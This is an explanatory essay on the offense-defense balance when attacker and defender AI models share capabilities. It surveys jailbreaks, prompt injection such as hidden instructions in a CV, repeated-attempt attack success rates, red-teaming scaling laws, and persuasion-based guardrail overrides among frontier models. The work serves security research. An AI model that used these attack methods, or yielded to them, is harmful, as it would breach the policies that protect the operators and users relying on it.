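# Offense-Defense Balance When Attacker and Defender AI Models Have the Same Capabilities

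## What it means for attack or defence to have the advantage

The offense-defense balance is the relative advantage of attackers or defenders in a contest between them. Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to go to war, and computer security scholars later adopted it. Language models add a new case, because a company can use a model to defend something while someone else uses the same model, or an equally capable one, to attack it.

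An airline might use a model to run its customer-service chat. The model can look up bookings and issue refunds, but its instructions forbid refunding a basic-economy ticket unless the airline cancelled the flight. A second copy of the same model plays a customer who wants a refund on a basic-economy ticket even though the flight left on time. The refund rule is the *policy*, meaning the rules a defending model should uphold. For another model, the policy might be to refuse dangerous requests or to obey its developer. The copy handling refunds is the *defender*, and the copy posing as a customer is the *attacker*. The defender is also the *target*, the model under attack, unless the airline puts separate filters or checkers around it. A breach occurs when the forbidden refund goes through. If the defender just gets confused and refunds nobody, the attacker has not won.

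*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested a close version of this contest, with OpenAI's GPT-4o on both sides. The attacker knew the policy and had planning helpers running on another model. It won 70% of single attempts against an airline's rules but 2.5% against a shop's rule that customers must first prove their identity, so giving both sides the same model does not determine which one wins.

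Attacks on a model come in two main kinds. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its policy forbids. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the model's own user, who types to it directly. In *prompt injection*, an outsider puts instructions into something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to get the model to follow them. NIST calls this the indirect form, since a user can also type overriding instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. A language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so he thinks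 developers may never remove the risk completely.

The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack causes a breach. Testers commonly count a case as a breach if any of the allowed attempts works, so the rate means little without the number of attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) plots developer-reported rates for prompt injection within 10 attempts, which fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but stayed fairly high. The ASR also depends on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and got an ASR of 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The ASR was 2.7% when replies were judged on whether they were specific and convincing. Many of the replies counted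 as successes on one model had only translated the request back into English.

### Two kinds of advantage

Attack or defence can have the advantage in two senses. A side has the *advantage at equal resources* if it wins more often when both sides have the same model and budget. A side has the *advantage from added resources* if it gains more when both sides receive the same increase, such as a better model or ten times the computation. The invented figures below show how one side can have the first advantage while the other has the second.

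| Invented contest | ASR now, one attempt | ASR after both sides get ten times the computation | Ahead at equal resources | Gains from the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund chat | 70% | 55% | Attacker | Defender |
| Email assistant | 5% | 20% | Defender | Attacker |

The refund desk loses more often than it wins both before and after the upgrade, yet the upgrade helped it. The email assistant still holds four times in five, but its owner should dread another upgrade. (Two measurements do not make a trend, of course, and the next tenfold increase could go the other way.)

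Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers it more useful to know how the balance shifts than where it stands, since the aim is to push it towards defence wherever it is now. That seems right for someone choosing which research to fund, but an airline deciding whether to let a model issue refunds at all needs to know where the balance stands.

The balance has other meanings that an ASR does not capture. Lohn's list includes the money each side spends, the damage done and the inconvenience of living with the defences. An ASR leaves out the damage because it counts a wrongly refunded ticket and a stolen passenger database as one breach each. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines the balance as the comparative investment each side needs to win, which suits formal models of what happens when both sides invest more.

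### One success against an unbroken record

An attacker seeking a refund they aren't owed can usually try again after failing, and needs to succeed only once. The defending model has to refuse every such attempt, but it can't simply refuse all refunds, because it would be useless if it didn't pay the customers who are owed money.

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that the defender stops fifty attempts in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. In general, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the chance per attempt. Nguyen and colleagues use this formula to show that a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts, even though the attack itself has not improved. To keep the airline's risk over fifty attempts to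 2%, the defender could fail only about once in 2,500 attempts.

Real models show the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from Meta. None succeeded when each was tried once, but when each was tried a hundred times, half drew at least one reply that the stricter judge classified as harmful. In an informal check by hand, the figure was about 42%.

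Still, the 64% holds only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which they often are not. An attacker that sends the same text fifty times to a model set to always give its most likely answer will get the same refusal every time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated draws count as separate attempts only when something random varies between them, either in the attacker's wording or in the target and its defences. The paper recommends checking this by counting the distinct responses.

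Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose the airline faces fifty kinds of dishonest request, of which one always works and the rest never do. The ASR is 2% after one attempt at each, and still 2% after fifty. For the same average success rate on a single attempt, differences in difficulty can only lower the ASR after fifty attempts below 64%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of success chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where a small α means that many requests are nearly immune. If α is 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share to a tenth of what it was. If every request were equally easy,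 the same increase would leave almost nothing unbroken. Using 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error below two percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline method.

Comparing attacks at a single attempt can be misleading. In tests against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes simple alterations to the text was at first less successful than a rival called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

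The formula can also give a figure that is too low. If an attacker learns from each refusal, its fiftieth attempt will be better than its first, and 64% will be an underestimate.

Defenders can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If the airline allows five attempts per customer, the chance of a breach in the example drops below 10%. If it sets no limit but each failed attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting the account closed, the attacker's chance is about 17% however long it keeps going. This protection works only while accounts are hard to get, because an attacker with five of them is back to about a 60% chance. Lohn makes the same argument about computer networks, where each extra attempt raises the risk of discovery and an attacker that is discovered can lose its tools and infrastructure. Prompt injection also tends to need some trial and error, so David C advises watching for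 failed tool calls, which may expose an attack in its early stages.

The defender's dilemma is security writers' term for the need to hold everywhere. TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) describes the reverse, in which an intruder leaves many traces and the defender needs to notice only one of them to respond. Similarly, an attacker that needs only one successful campaign may have to get past every layer of defence within it. If a checker behind the refund model stops nine out of ten breaches that would otherwise get through, the chance of a breach falls from 2% to 0.2% per attempt, and the chance of at least one in fifty attempts is about 10%. This again assumes independence, and a checker that is a third copy of the same model may well fail on the same story.

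Checking for fraud also burdens honest users. With 10,000 honest conversations a day, a check that wrongly flags 1% of them turns away 100 customers, quite possibly more than the number of fraudsters. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers face similar drawbacks, since cutting off suspicious users can hinder legitimate research and filtering inputs and outputs takes extra computation.

Some attackers need more than one success. An intruder that wants to stay inside a network may have to break in again each time the defender expels it. When reliability matters, *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. By that standard, the attack on the refund desk, which succeeds 2% of the time, scores 0.04% over two attempts. The same attack can therefore look strong or negligible depending on the counting rule.

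### What "same capabilities" can mean

In the strictest sense, attacker and defender have the same capabilities when they run on *the same weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Even then, they may not perform equally well. Developers train commercial models to refuse harmful work, so a copy may refuse to lie to an airline or write a jailbreak, and the experiment then measures refusals as well as skill. An attacker who controls the weights can remove the refusals with further training, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. The two sides then no longer have the same weights, though their models may still contain much the same knowledge.

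Models with identical weights may also find the same attack techniques. Lohn imagines a strong defender that has blocked a million techniques and a weaker attacker that knows a thousand. If both draw at random from a larger pool, the attacker needs only one technique that the defender hasn't blocked. But if the stronger system finds everything the weaker one finds, only an equally capable attacker has a chance. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case than two unrelated models are, which would favour a defender that has time to search first and can fix what it finds.

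In a looser sense, two models have the same capabilities if they get the same score on a general benchmark. The *capability gap* is the difference between the attacker's score and the target's, so a gap of zero means equal measured capability. But general exam questions don't test whether a model can tell a plausible lie about a cancelled flight or catch one. Attack and defence are also different tasks in computer security, where the attacker hides a program inside a running system and the defender has to find and remove it.

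Researchers can instead give both sides the same compute, for example the same *inference compute*, which is the computation a model uses while answering or attacking. Giving them the same number of attempts does not ensure this. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack that ran 250 rounds of search, with 512 candidates in each, to produce a single final response per request. That counts as one attempt, but so does another attack that sent one ready-made prompt.

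Finally, the sides might have *the same cost*, and it matters whether the budget is per conversation or in total. Say the airline handles 10,000 conversations a day, of which 20 are attacks. One extra cent of checking on each conversation costs it $100. Attackers with the same $100 can spend $5 on each attempt, 500 times what the airline adds per conversation. The airline cannot concentrate its money in the same way because it does not know which 20 conversations are attacks.

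None of these definitions makes the two sides equal in information or in the order of moves. An attacker may know everything about the target, including its weights, or may only be able to chat with it. The airline's defender also has an information advantage, because it can look up whether the flight really left. The airline has to set up its defence first and leave it in place while attackers probe it and choose when to strike. But the airline also decides what the model is able to do, so it can limit its losses in advance, for example by requiring a human signature for refunds above $200.

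### Logits and Elo ratings

Percentages are awkward for comparing gains. A two-point rise in ASR from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the attacker's odds, while a two-point rise from 50% to 52% increases them by only about 8%. Researchers therefore often convert a probability *p* into a *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An even chance has a logit of zero, and a 2% chance has a logit of about −3.9. Adding a given amount to the logit always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

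An *Elo rating*, which comes from chess, is a score computed from wins and losses. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. Elo differences are logits on another scale. A model needs separate ratings for attack and defence, since it can be good at one and poor at the other, and both ratings depend on what counts as a game. The attacker with a 2% chance per attempt will almost certainly lose if a game is one attempt, but will probably win if a game is fifty attempts and one success is enough.

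## Why equal growth on both sides can still shift the balance

In the invented figures for the refund chat and the email assistant, both sides got ten times the computation, yet one contest moved towards the defender and the other towards the attacker. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study which side gains when both rivals invest more in a war or cyberattack. In their models of ground invasions and of the hunt for software flaws, growth favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

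Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a *contest success function*, F(*A*, *D*), which gives the success an attacker can expect when it invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Success might mean territory captured or passwords stolen, and investment might mean money, troops or skill. Earlier writers often reduced the balance to one ratio, such as an attacker needing $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes $6 million would just overcome $2 million, which need not be true. For example, a wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an army can walk round the half-length wall.

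The balance can be measured at each level of investment in two ways. One is to fix the ratio between the two budgets and plot the attacker's success as both budgets grow. If the budgets are equal, the height of the curve shows the attacker's success at each budget size, and the slope shows how much the attacker gains or loses as both sides spend more. The other is to fix the outcome and track the ratio of budgets needed to produce it. The two measures usually move in the same direction.

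### Gaps first, then saturation

Suppose an army invades across a front with ten places to attack. Each place has room for one unit of troops per side, and one unit of defenders cancels two units of attackers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops in as few places as possible. If each side has one unit, the attacker's unit meets a tenth of a unit of defenders, which cancels 0.2 units, so 0.8 gets through. With two units each, 1.2 gets through. With four units each, 0.8 gets through again, and with five nothing does, because every place now holds half a unit of defenders, enough to cancel a full unit of attackers.

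The software model works in much the same way. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's developers and users don't know about, and an attacker acquires one by finding a flaw that the defenders have missed. If the software has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the expected number of zero-days is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds each one with probability *q*. On average, the attacker ends up with 100*q*(1 − *q*) flaws that the defender missed, where 100*q* is the number the attacker finds and 1 − *q* is the share of those that the defender misses. This comes to 9 flaws when *q* is 0.1, 25 when *q* is 0.5, and 9 when *q* is 0.9. Doubling *q* for both sides from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore gives the attacker 7 more of these flaws, while doubling it from 0.45 to 0.9 gives the attacker about 16 fewer.

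The defender benefits only if it keeps up. If its *q* stays at 0.1 while the attacker's rises to 0.9, the attacker has 81 flaws to choose from.

Counting flaws also understates the risk at the right-hand end of the curve, because an attacker that needs only one flaw is almost as well off with 9 as with 25. When *q* is 0.9 for both sides, the attacker still has at least one unfixed flaw more than 99.9% of the time. That chance falls to about 63% when *q* is 0.99 and about 10% when *q* is 0.999. Equal improvement does eventually favor the defender, but it barely reduces this attacker's chance of having a usable flaw until *q* is above 0.9.

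Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together enough to produce OD-scaling:

- Full coverage of any one point stops nearly every attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point where its own coverage far exceeds the defender's.
- The attack as a whole fails if every point holds, and achieves something if any point gives way.

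Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every point. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. About 9% of the missiles get past both, or roughly one from a salvo of ten and nine from a salvo of a hundred, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger salvo. The ship could prevent this only by firing so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way. Equal growth in missiles and interceptors therefore keeps helping the attacker.

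For simplicity, the software model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear during the contest, and that finds grow in proportion to effort until the flaws run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds when the two sides' finds are somewhat correlated and effort has diminishing returns. But when the attacker and the defender run the same AI model, the correlation could be large enough to matter more than the level of investment.

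### When both sides run the same search

The table below extends the 100-flaw example. In the middle case, each flaw has a one-in-two chance of producing the same result in both searches, and otherwise the searches are independent. The numbers are illustrative.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's zero-days, independent searches | Half-shared searches | Identical searches, defender first |
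|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

More overlap between the two searches lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. If the searches are identical and the defender goes first and fixes what it finds, the attacker finds nothing, however weak the shared model is. But if the attacker goes first, it has all 90 flaws in the bottom row to use until the defender finds and fixes them.

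Two runs of one model are rarely identical, because the model's output is partly random. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI systems that test networks by attacking them, gives an upper limit on the probability that two runs match. If each decision has at most a probability *k* of coming out the same way in both runs, two runs of *L* decisions match throughout with a probability of at most *k*^*L*. For 200 decisions that each recur 99% of the time, the limit is about 13%. However, runs that make different decisions can still find the same flaws, so the overlap in the flaws they find has to be measured.

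*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, with OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini. Each scan flagged between 125 and 147 places in the code. Together they flagged 243 places, and only 56 of these appeared in every scan. Even so, a single scan covered about 79% of what another reported. The paper estimates that this setup could flag about 302 places in all. If each scan had picked from those at random, it would have covered only about 44% of another's reports.

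That 79% probably overstates the protection a defender would get. The scans stopped before anyone confirmed the findings, and a fixed program gave the model the same 8,115 places to judge in every scan. The old version also contained 21 flaws that later became public. The program passed only five of them to the model. A typical scan reported one of those five, and the ten scans together reported four. An attacker and a defender who both used this tool would have missed the 16 flaws that the program left out, but an attacker with a different tool might have found them.

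Overlap was lower in *Mjolnir* (2026), which tested a team of AI agents on the firmware of security chips. Five runs with the same Gemini model found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run. Based on the paper's counts, any two runs shared about four of the roughly nine issues each one found. If a defender had run the search once and fixed what it found, about half of the issues in a second user's run of the same system would have remained unfixed.

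The way a model searches may matter as much as which model it is. In the Pillow experiment, one gpt-5-mini scan covered 78% of the findings of GPT-5.5, a much more expensive model judging the same candidates, so changing the model made little difference. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one model, Claude Mythos Preview, searching open-source software in two ways. Agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21 flaws. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266, using about four times as much text. Only 12 flaws were found both ways. A defender using the separate agents would therefore have left 254 flaws for an attacker using the group, while reversing the roles would have left the attacker 9. *Mjolnir* is a partial counterexample because changing the model within one system changed the findings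 a lot. Of the 44 issues reported by three models, 36 were reported by only one model.

Repeated AI scans seem to find familiar flaws most reliably. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models scan ten small JavaScript projects five times each. Of the 158 findings that matched results from a conventional scanner sold by Snyk, the researchers' employer, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared only once. Some of those 80 are surely false alarms, and the researchers counted a match whenever the type of flaw was the same, which inflates the first figure. Still, a defender should expect its own scan to cover familiar flaws better than unusual ones.

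An attacker can also deliberately avoid overlap with the defender's search. The 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* expects two searches with the same AI model to be "quite correlated", which helps defence. But it notes that attackers already concentrate on code they know defenders have not covered with fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on many generated inputs. The essay's guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code the model reviewed. If that guess is right, this code is already past the peak of the *q*(1 − *q*) curve, so better models on both sides would help the defender.

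Overlap hurts defenders too, because when they find a flaw, someone else has probably found it as well. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reports that independent groups using language models submit the same flaw during its embargo, the period in which maintainers keep it secret while they prepare a fix. A defender then has to finish the fix before someone uses the flaw, and the 100-flaw example doesn't include this time limit.

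### A queue of flaws, with attackers multiplying

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) uses a queueing model to account for time. New flaws keep appearing, and the defender must discover each one before it can join the queue for patching. The defender patches the queued flaws in order. Meanwhile, attackers gather around every unpatched flaw. Some arrive on their own, and each attacker already there attracts others, as when word of a working exploit spreads. Each attacker eventually exploits the flaw and leaves. The model is called a queue of branching processes because a branching process is a population that grows through its own members.

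Three rates decide what happens:

- *Attacker growth* is the rate at which each attacker attracts others, minus the rate at which attackers exploit the flaw and leave.
- *Discovery* is the rate at which the defender finds each flaw.
- *Effective patching* is the rate at which the defender can patch flaws, minus the rate at which new ones appear.

The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if attacker growth is slower than both discovery and effective patching. If attackers grow at rate *g*, their expected number after time *t* rises roughly as e^(*gt*). If the defender discovers flaws at rate *d*, the chance that a flaw is still undiscovered falls as e^(−*dt*). The product of the two is e^((*g* − *d*)*t*), which shrinks over time only when *d* is larger than *g*. If it doesn't shrink, the few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average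 is infinite, even though most flaws are exploited only a modest number of times. The same reasoning applies to flaws waiting to be patched.

The researchers then doubled the capabilities of both sides:

| | Before | After doubling both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

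Before the change, patching was the defender's slowest step, but it was faster than attacker growth. Doubling raised effective patching sixfold, because the defender could patch twice as fast while new flaws appeared at the same rate as before (1.0 − 0.8 became 2.0 − 0.8). Attacker growth rose nearly fourfold, because existing attackers attracted new ones twice as fast while attackers left at the same rate as before (0.40 − 0.25 became 0.80 − 0.25). Discovery only doubled, because nothing is subtracted from it. Discovery therefore became the defender's slowest step, and attacker growth overtook it.

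The result therefore depends on which rates the researchers left unchanged. If they had also doubled the rates at which new flaws appear and attackers leave, every rate in the table would have doubled. There would be twice as many exploits per month, but the average would still be 34 exploits per flaw. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, found the same pattern with an earlier model that treated attackers more simply. When they multiplied the rates of new flaws, exploitation and patching by four, the backlog of unpatched flaws stayed about the same size, but exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When they sped up the other two rates but not patching, exploits rose to 13.23.

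It also matters how the defender divides its effort. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of discovery and patching speed, the defender does best when discovery equals effective patching. In the doubled case, moving 0.35 from patching to discovery would make both 0.85, comfortably above attacker growth of 0.55. Their formula then gives an average of about 4 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the 34 before anyone improved. The same doubling can thus be a disaster or a clear gain for the defender, assuming that it can convert patching speed into discovery speed one for one. (Turning a release engineer into a bug hunter may not be that simple.)

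These numbers are made up for the example, and real attackers don't multiply forever. In a variant of the model where attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, the average stays finite. But the model also assumes that very long delays are rare. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects and found that long delays before a patch were much more common than an exponential curve would predict. If, as they conclude, the tail of those delays follows a power law, exponential growth in attackers at any rate would make the average infinite. A security team would probably get little use from the model's exact threshold, but would benefit from checking which step is slowest after each upgrade.

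### From software flaws to a model's policy

The airline's refund model also has weaknesses, but they are harder to count than software flaws. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^500 possible messages of 100 fragments each, too many for any defender to cover one at a time. In the software formula, if the number of flaws grows without limit while both sides' effort stays the same, the share the defender has covered approaches zero and the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. Extra investment by both sides would then always help the attacker, as it does at the left end of the *q*(1 − *q*) curve.

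It probably makes more sense to count distinct tricks than single messages, though. If the airline trains its model to reject one forged cancellation notice, the model may learn to reject most forged notices, whatever their wording. There might be few enough tricks to cover, even though there are too many possible messages. So whether the defender can ever saturate the space depends on how far each round of training generalises, which experiments on adversarial training can measure.

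The condition that full coverage stops nearly every attack is also less likely to hold for a model than for ordinary software. A correct software patch removes a flaw from every copy that installs it. Training a model against a trick usually makes the trick less likely to work without stopping it completely, and may make the model suspicious of honest customers with similar stories. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain harmful requests, the sort a developer would cover first, even these sometimes got through after many tries.

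If coverage is never complete, refusing attacks looks more like shooting down missiles. Say the airline runs two independent checks on every conversation, and each catches 90% of the breaches that reach it. One breach in a hundred gets through. If attacks and checks both grow tenfold, each conversation still gets two checks and the ASR per attempt stays the same, but the airline grants ten times as many forbidden refunds. Matching the attackers' volume doesn't prevent that increase. Better checks would help, as would more checks per conversation if they didn't all fail on the same story.

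The conditions that favour the attacker apply readily when both sides are AI systems. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round, so it leaves out an attacker that learns from each refusal.

Overlap between the attacks each side finds could still protect the defender, even when the number of possible attacks is unlimited. The airline only needs to cover the tricks its attackers will actually try, and a copy of the attacker's model is a good way to find them. Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choice from a huge range of options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name. An airline that rehearses against a copy of its own model would probably see many of the opening moves that a real attacker with that model would use. It would be less likely to see the tenth move of an attacker that has adapted to nine refusals, or the moves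 of an attacker that started from unusual instructions.

The queue model applies only partly to jailbreaks. A developer also has to discover a new jailbreak and then fix it, while people who know about it share it, so a faster fix helps little if the developer doesn't notice the jailbreak for a month. But a developer can retrain a model against many jailbreaks at once, which a first-come-first-served queue doesn't describe, and some of the old jailbreaks may still work on the retrained model.

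How well the software models apply also depends on the policy. The airline can have ordinary code check every refund against the flight record before paying it. Customers can still tell the model endless stories, but there are only a few ways to issue a refund, and a bug in the checking code is an ordinary software flaw that a patch can remove. For a rule against helping people make poisons, there is no comparable record to check, so the defender has to judge the conversation itself.

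## General capability of the attacking and defending models

A stronger base model is the simplest improvement for both sides to share. Once a developer releases one, the airline can use it to handle refund requests and a fraudster can use it to invent excuses. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) tested jailbreaks on more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, with 29 different targets. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Stronger models were better attackers and harder targets, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

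The attackers had up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. They used four kinds of jailbreak, all written in ordinary language that a human tester might use. In the first, the attacker rewrites its request after each refusal. In the second, it explores several rewrites in parallel and abandons the unpromising ones. In the third, it uses techniques of human persuasion, and in the fourth, it leads up to the request gradually over a conversation.

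The researchers first removed the attackers' refusal training so that the results would reflect skill rather than willingness to attack. The targets kept their refusal training, so even a model facing its own copy had slightly different weights. The attacker could also change its approach after a refusal, while the target did not change during the attack.

### The capability-gap curve

To measure general capability, Panfilov and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. They converted each model's score into a logit and defined the capability gap as the attacker's logit minus the target's. Their fitted curve is

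logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The −0.79 sets the attack success rate (ASR) when the two scores are equal, and the 1.73 sets how steeply the ASR changes with the difference between the scores.

If an attacker scores 62% and a target scores 85%, their logits are ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49 and ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73, a gap of about −1.245. Multiplying the gap by the slope, which is coincidentally also 1.73, gives −2.15. Subtracting 0.79 gives −2.94, which converts to an attack success rate of about 5%.

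| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap in logits | Predicted ASR, up to 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 0 | 31% |
| 62% | 85% | −1.245 | 5% |
| 85% | 62% | +1.245 | 80% |

The attacker needs a lead of 0.79/1.73, or about 0.46 logits, for an even contest. This means its odds of answering an exam question correctly must be about 1.6 times the target's. For example, if the target scores 70%, the attacker must score about 79%.

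By this measure the defender has the advantage at equal resources, since it resists the attacker on about two requests in three. That is still a poor record for a rule against helping people make poisons. If the attempts were independent and every request equally hard, a 31% success rate over 25 attempts would correspond to about 1.5% per attempt, though neither condition is likely to hold here.

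### What equal gains do

The formula depends only on the gap, so neither side gains an advantage when both sides' odds of answering correctly rise by the same factor. If a new generation of models doubles both sides' odds, the 62% attacker rises to 77% and the 85% target rises to 92%, but the predicted ASR stays at 5%. One-sided upgrades have large effects. Starting from equal scores, doubling the attacker's odds raises the predicted ASR from 31% to 60%, while doubling the target's odds lowers it to 12%.

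Equal gains in percentage points help whichever side was already ahead, because a ten-point gain has a larger effect near the top of the scale. If the 62% attacker and the 85% target each gain ten points, the predicted ASR falls from 5% to 1.4%. If the 85% model is the attacker and the 62% model is the target, the same gains raise the predicted ASR from 80% to 94%.

It would be a mistake to treat the unchanged ASR as an experimental finding. A more general curve would give each side its own slope:

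logit(ASR) = *a* × attacker's logit − *b* × target's logit + *c*.

A curve based on the gap requires the slopes *a* and *b* to be equal. Suppose instead that *a* is 1.73 and *b* is 1.4. A gain of one logit on both sides would then raise an ASR of 31% to 39%. If *b* were 2.0, the same gain would lower the ASR from 31% to 26%. A fairly small difference between the slopes would thus determine whether the attacker or the defender benefits from better models.

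The evidence for the attacker's slope is better than the evidence for the target's. The curve is meant to predict the ASR for a given target as the attackers vary, and comparing attackers on one target is fairly clean because all of them have had their refusal training removed. Estimating *b* means comparing different targets, which differ in much more than their exam scores. A developer that builds a stronger model usually also has newer safety methods, and more money and experience to apply them. Some of the robustness that *b* measures may come from this safety work rather than from capability. If so, an airline that upgrades to a stronger model whose developer skimped on safety training would get less protection than the formula predicts, while the fraudster would get the full benefit of upgrading.

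Panfilov and colleagues call their result a scaling law, but "law" seems too strong for a line fitted to the models that existed at the time. They did not raise one model's capability while holding everything else fixed, so the next generation of models may not fall on the same line.

### Where the curve fits badly

Meta's early Llama models were far more robust than their exam scores predict, probably because Meta gave them unusually heavy training to refuse requests. Nguyen and colleagues found Llama 2-7B resistant to first attempts, which fits this explanation.

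A target like this lowers the whole curve. Suppose, for illustration, that its constant is −3 instead of −0.79. An equally capable attacker would then succeed on about 5% of requests, and would need about 3.6 times the target's odds on the exam to get back to 31%. Safety training can therefore protect a target as much as a large lead in general capability, at least against these attacks. However, some of that robustness may make the target less useful to honest users, which the ASR does not measure.

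MMLU-Pro also has to serve as a proxy for two skills it does not test, which are persuading a model to do something and noticing such attempts. Nakash and colleagues ran contests between copies of GPT-4o, so the gap in MMLU-Pro scores was always zero. The attacker usually got around the airline's rules but hardly ever got past the shop's identity check, and a curve that depends only on the gap cannot predict both results.

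Small errors in exam scores matter most near the top of the scale. The predicted attack success rate (ASR) is 39% if the attacker scores 90% and the target 88%, but 24% if the scores are swapped. A few badly written exam questions could account for a two-point difference between equally capable models.

### Persuasion and other attack skills

Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more strongly with the attacker's scores on the social-science subjects in MMLU-Pro, including psychology, than with its scores on some other subjects. This makes sense for attacks that rely on persuading a model, since knowing how people respond to pressure helps more than knowing chemistry. The researchers conclude that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

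The correlation does not prove that teaching a model psychology would make it a better attacker, since models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others. But if persuasion makes an attacker strong, an upgrade may not help attack and defense equally. Training a model to be more persuasive might make it a better attacker without making it more resistant to jailbreaks. Improving only its algebra may not noticeably change either ability.

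In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), several models used the same fixed collection of strategies to attack Google's Gemini 4 Argon with prompt injections. Models that scored higher on ExploitBench, a test of finding software flaws and demonstrating that they are usable, generally succeeded more often. Argon, which was also one of the attackers, was better than weaker models at wording injections to arouse little suspicion and at making the forbidden action look like a necessary part of the user's task.

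This result supports the attacker's half of the curve with a much newer model and a benchmark closer to the actual task. The comparison used only one target, so it doesn't measure how much more resistant a stronger target is.

### Tests on newer models

The target's half of the curve has held up less well. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida et al., 2026) tested three leading models against one another and against copies of themselves: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and xAI's Grok 4.20. The attacker posed as a user who wanted a persuasive essay against an established fact, such as evolution or the Holocaust, and had one five-turn conversation to get it. Each pairing had ten conversations on each of six topics. A conversation counted as a breach if the target wrote the essay at any point.

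| Attacker | ASR against Grok 4.20 | ASR against Qwen3.5 | ASR against Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

These models are roughly similar in general capability, so the curve predicts an ASR near 31% for every pairing. The nine pairings average 29%, but this is probably luck, since the requests, the attacks and the number of attempts all differ from those behind the curve. The variation between pairings is more informative than the average. When a model faced its own copy, so the gap was exactly zero, the ASR was 0% for Grok, 28% for Qwen and 65% for Opus.

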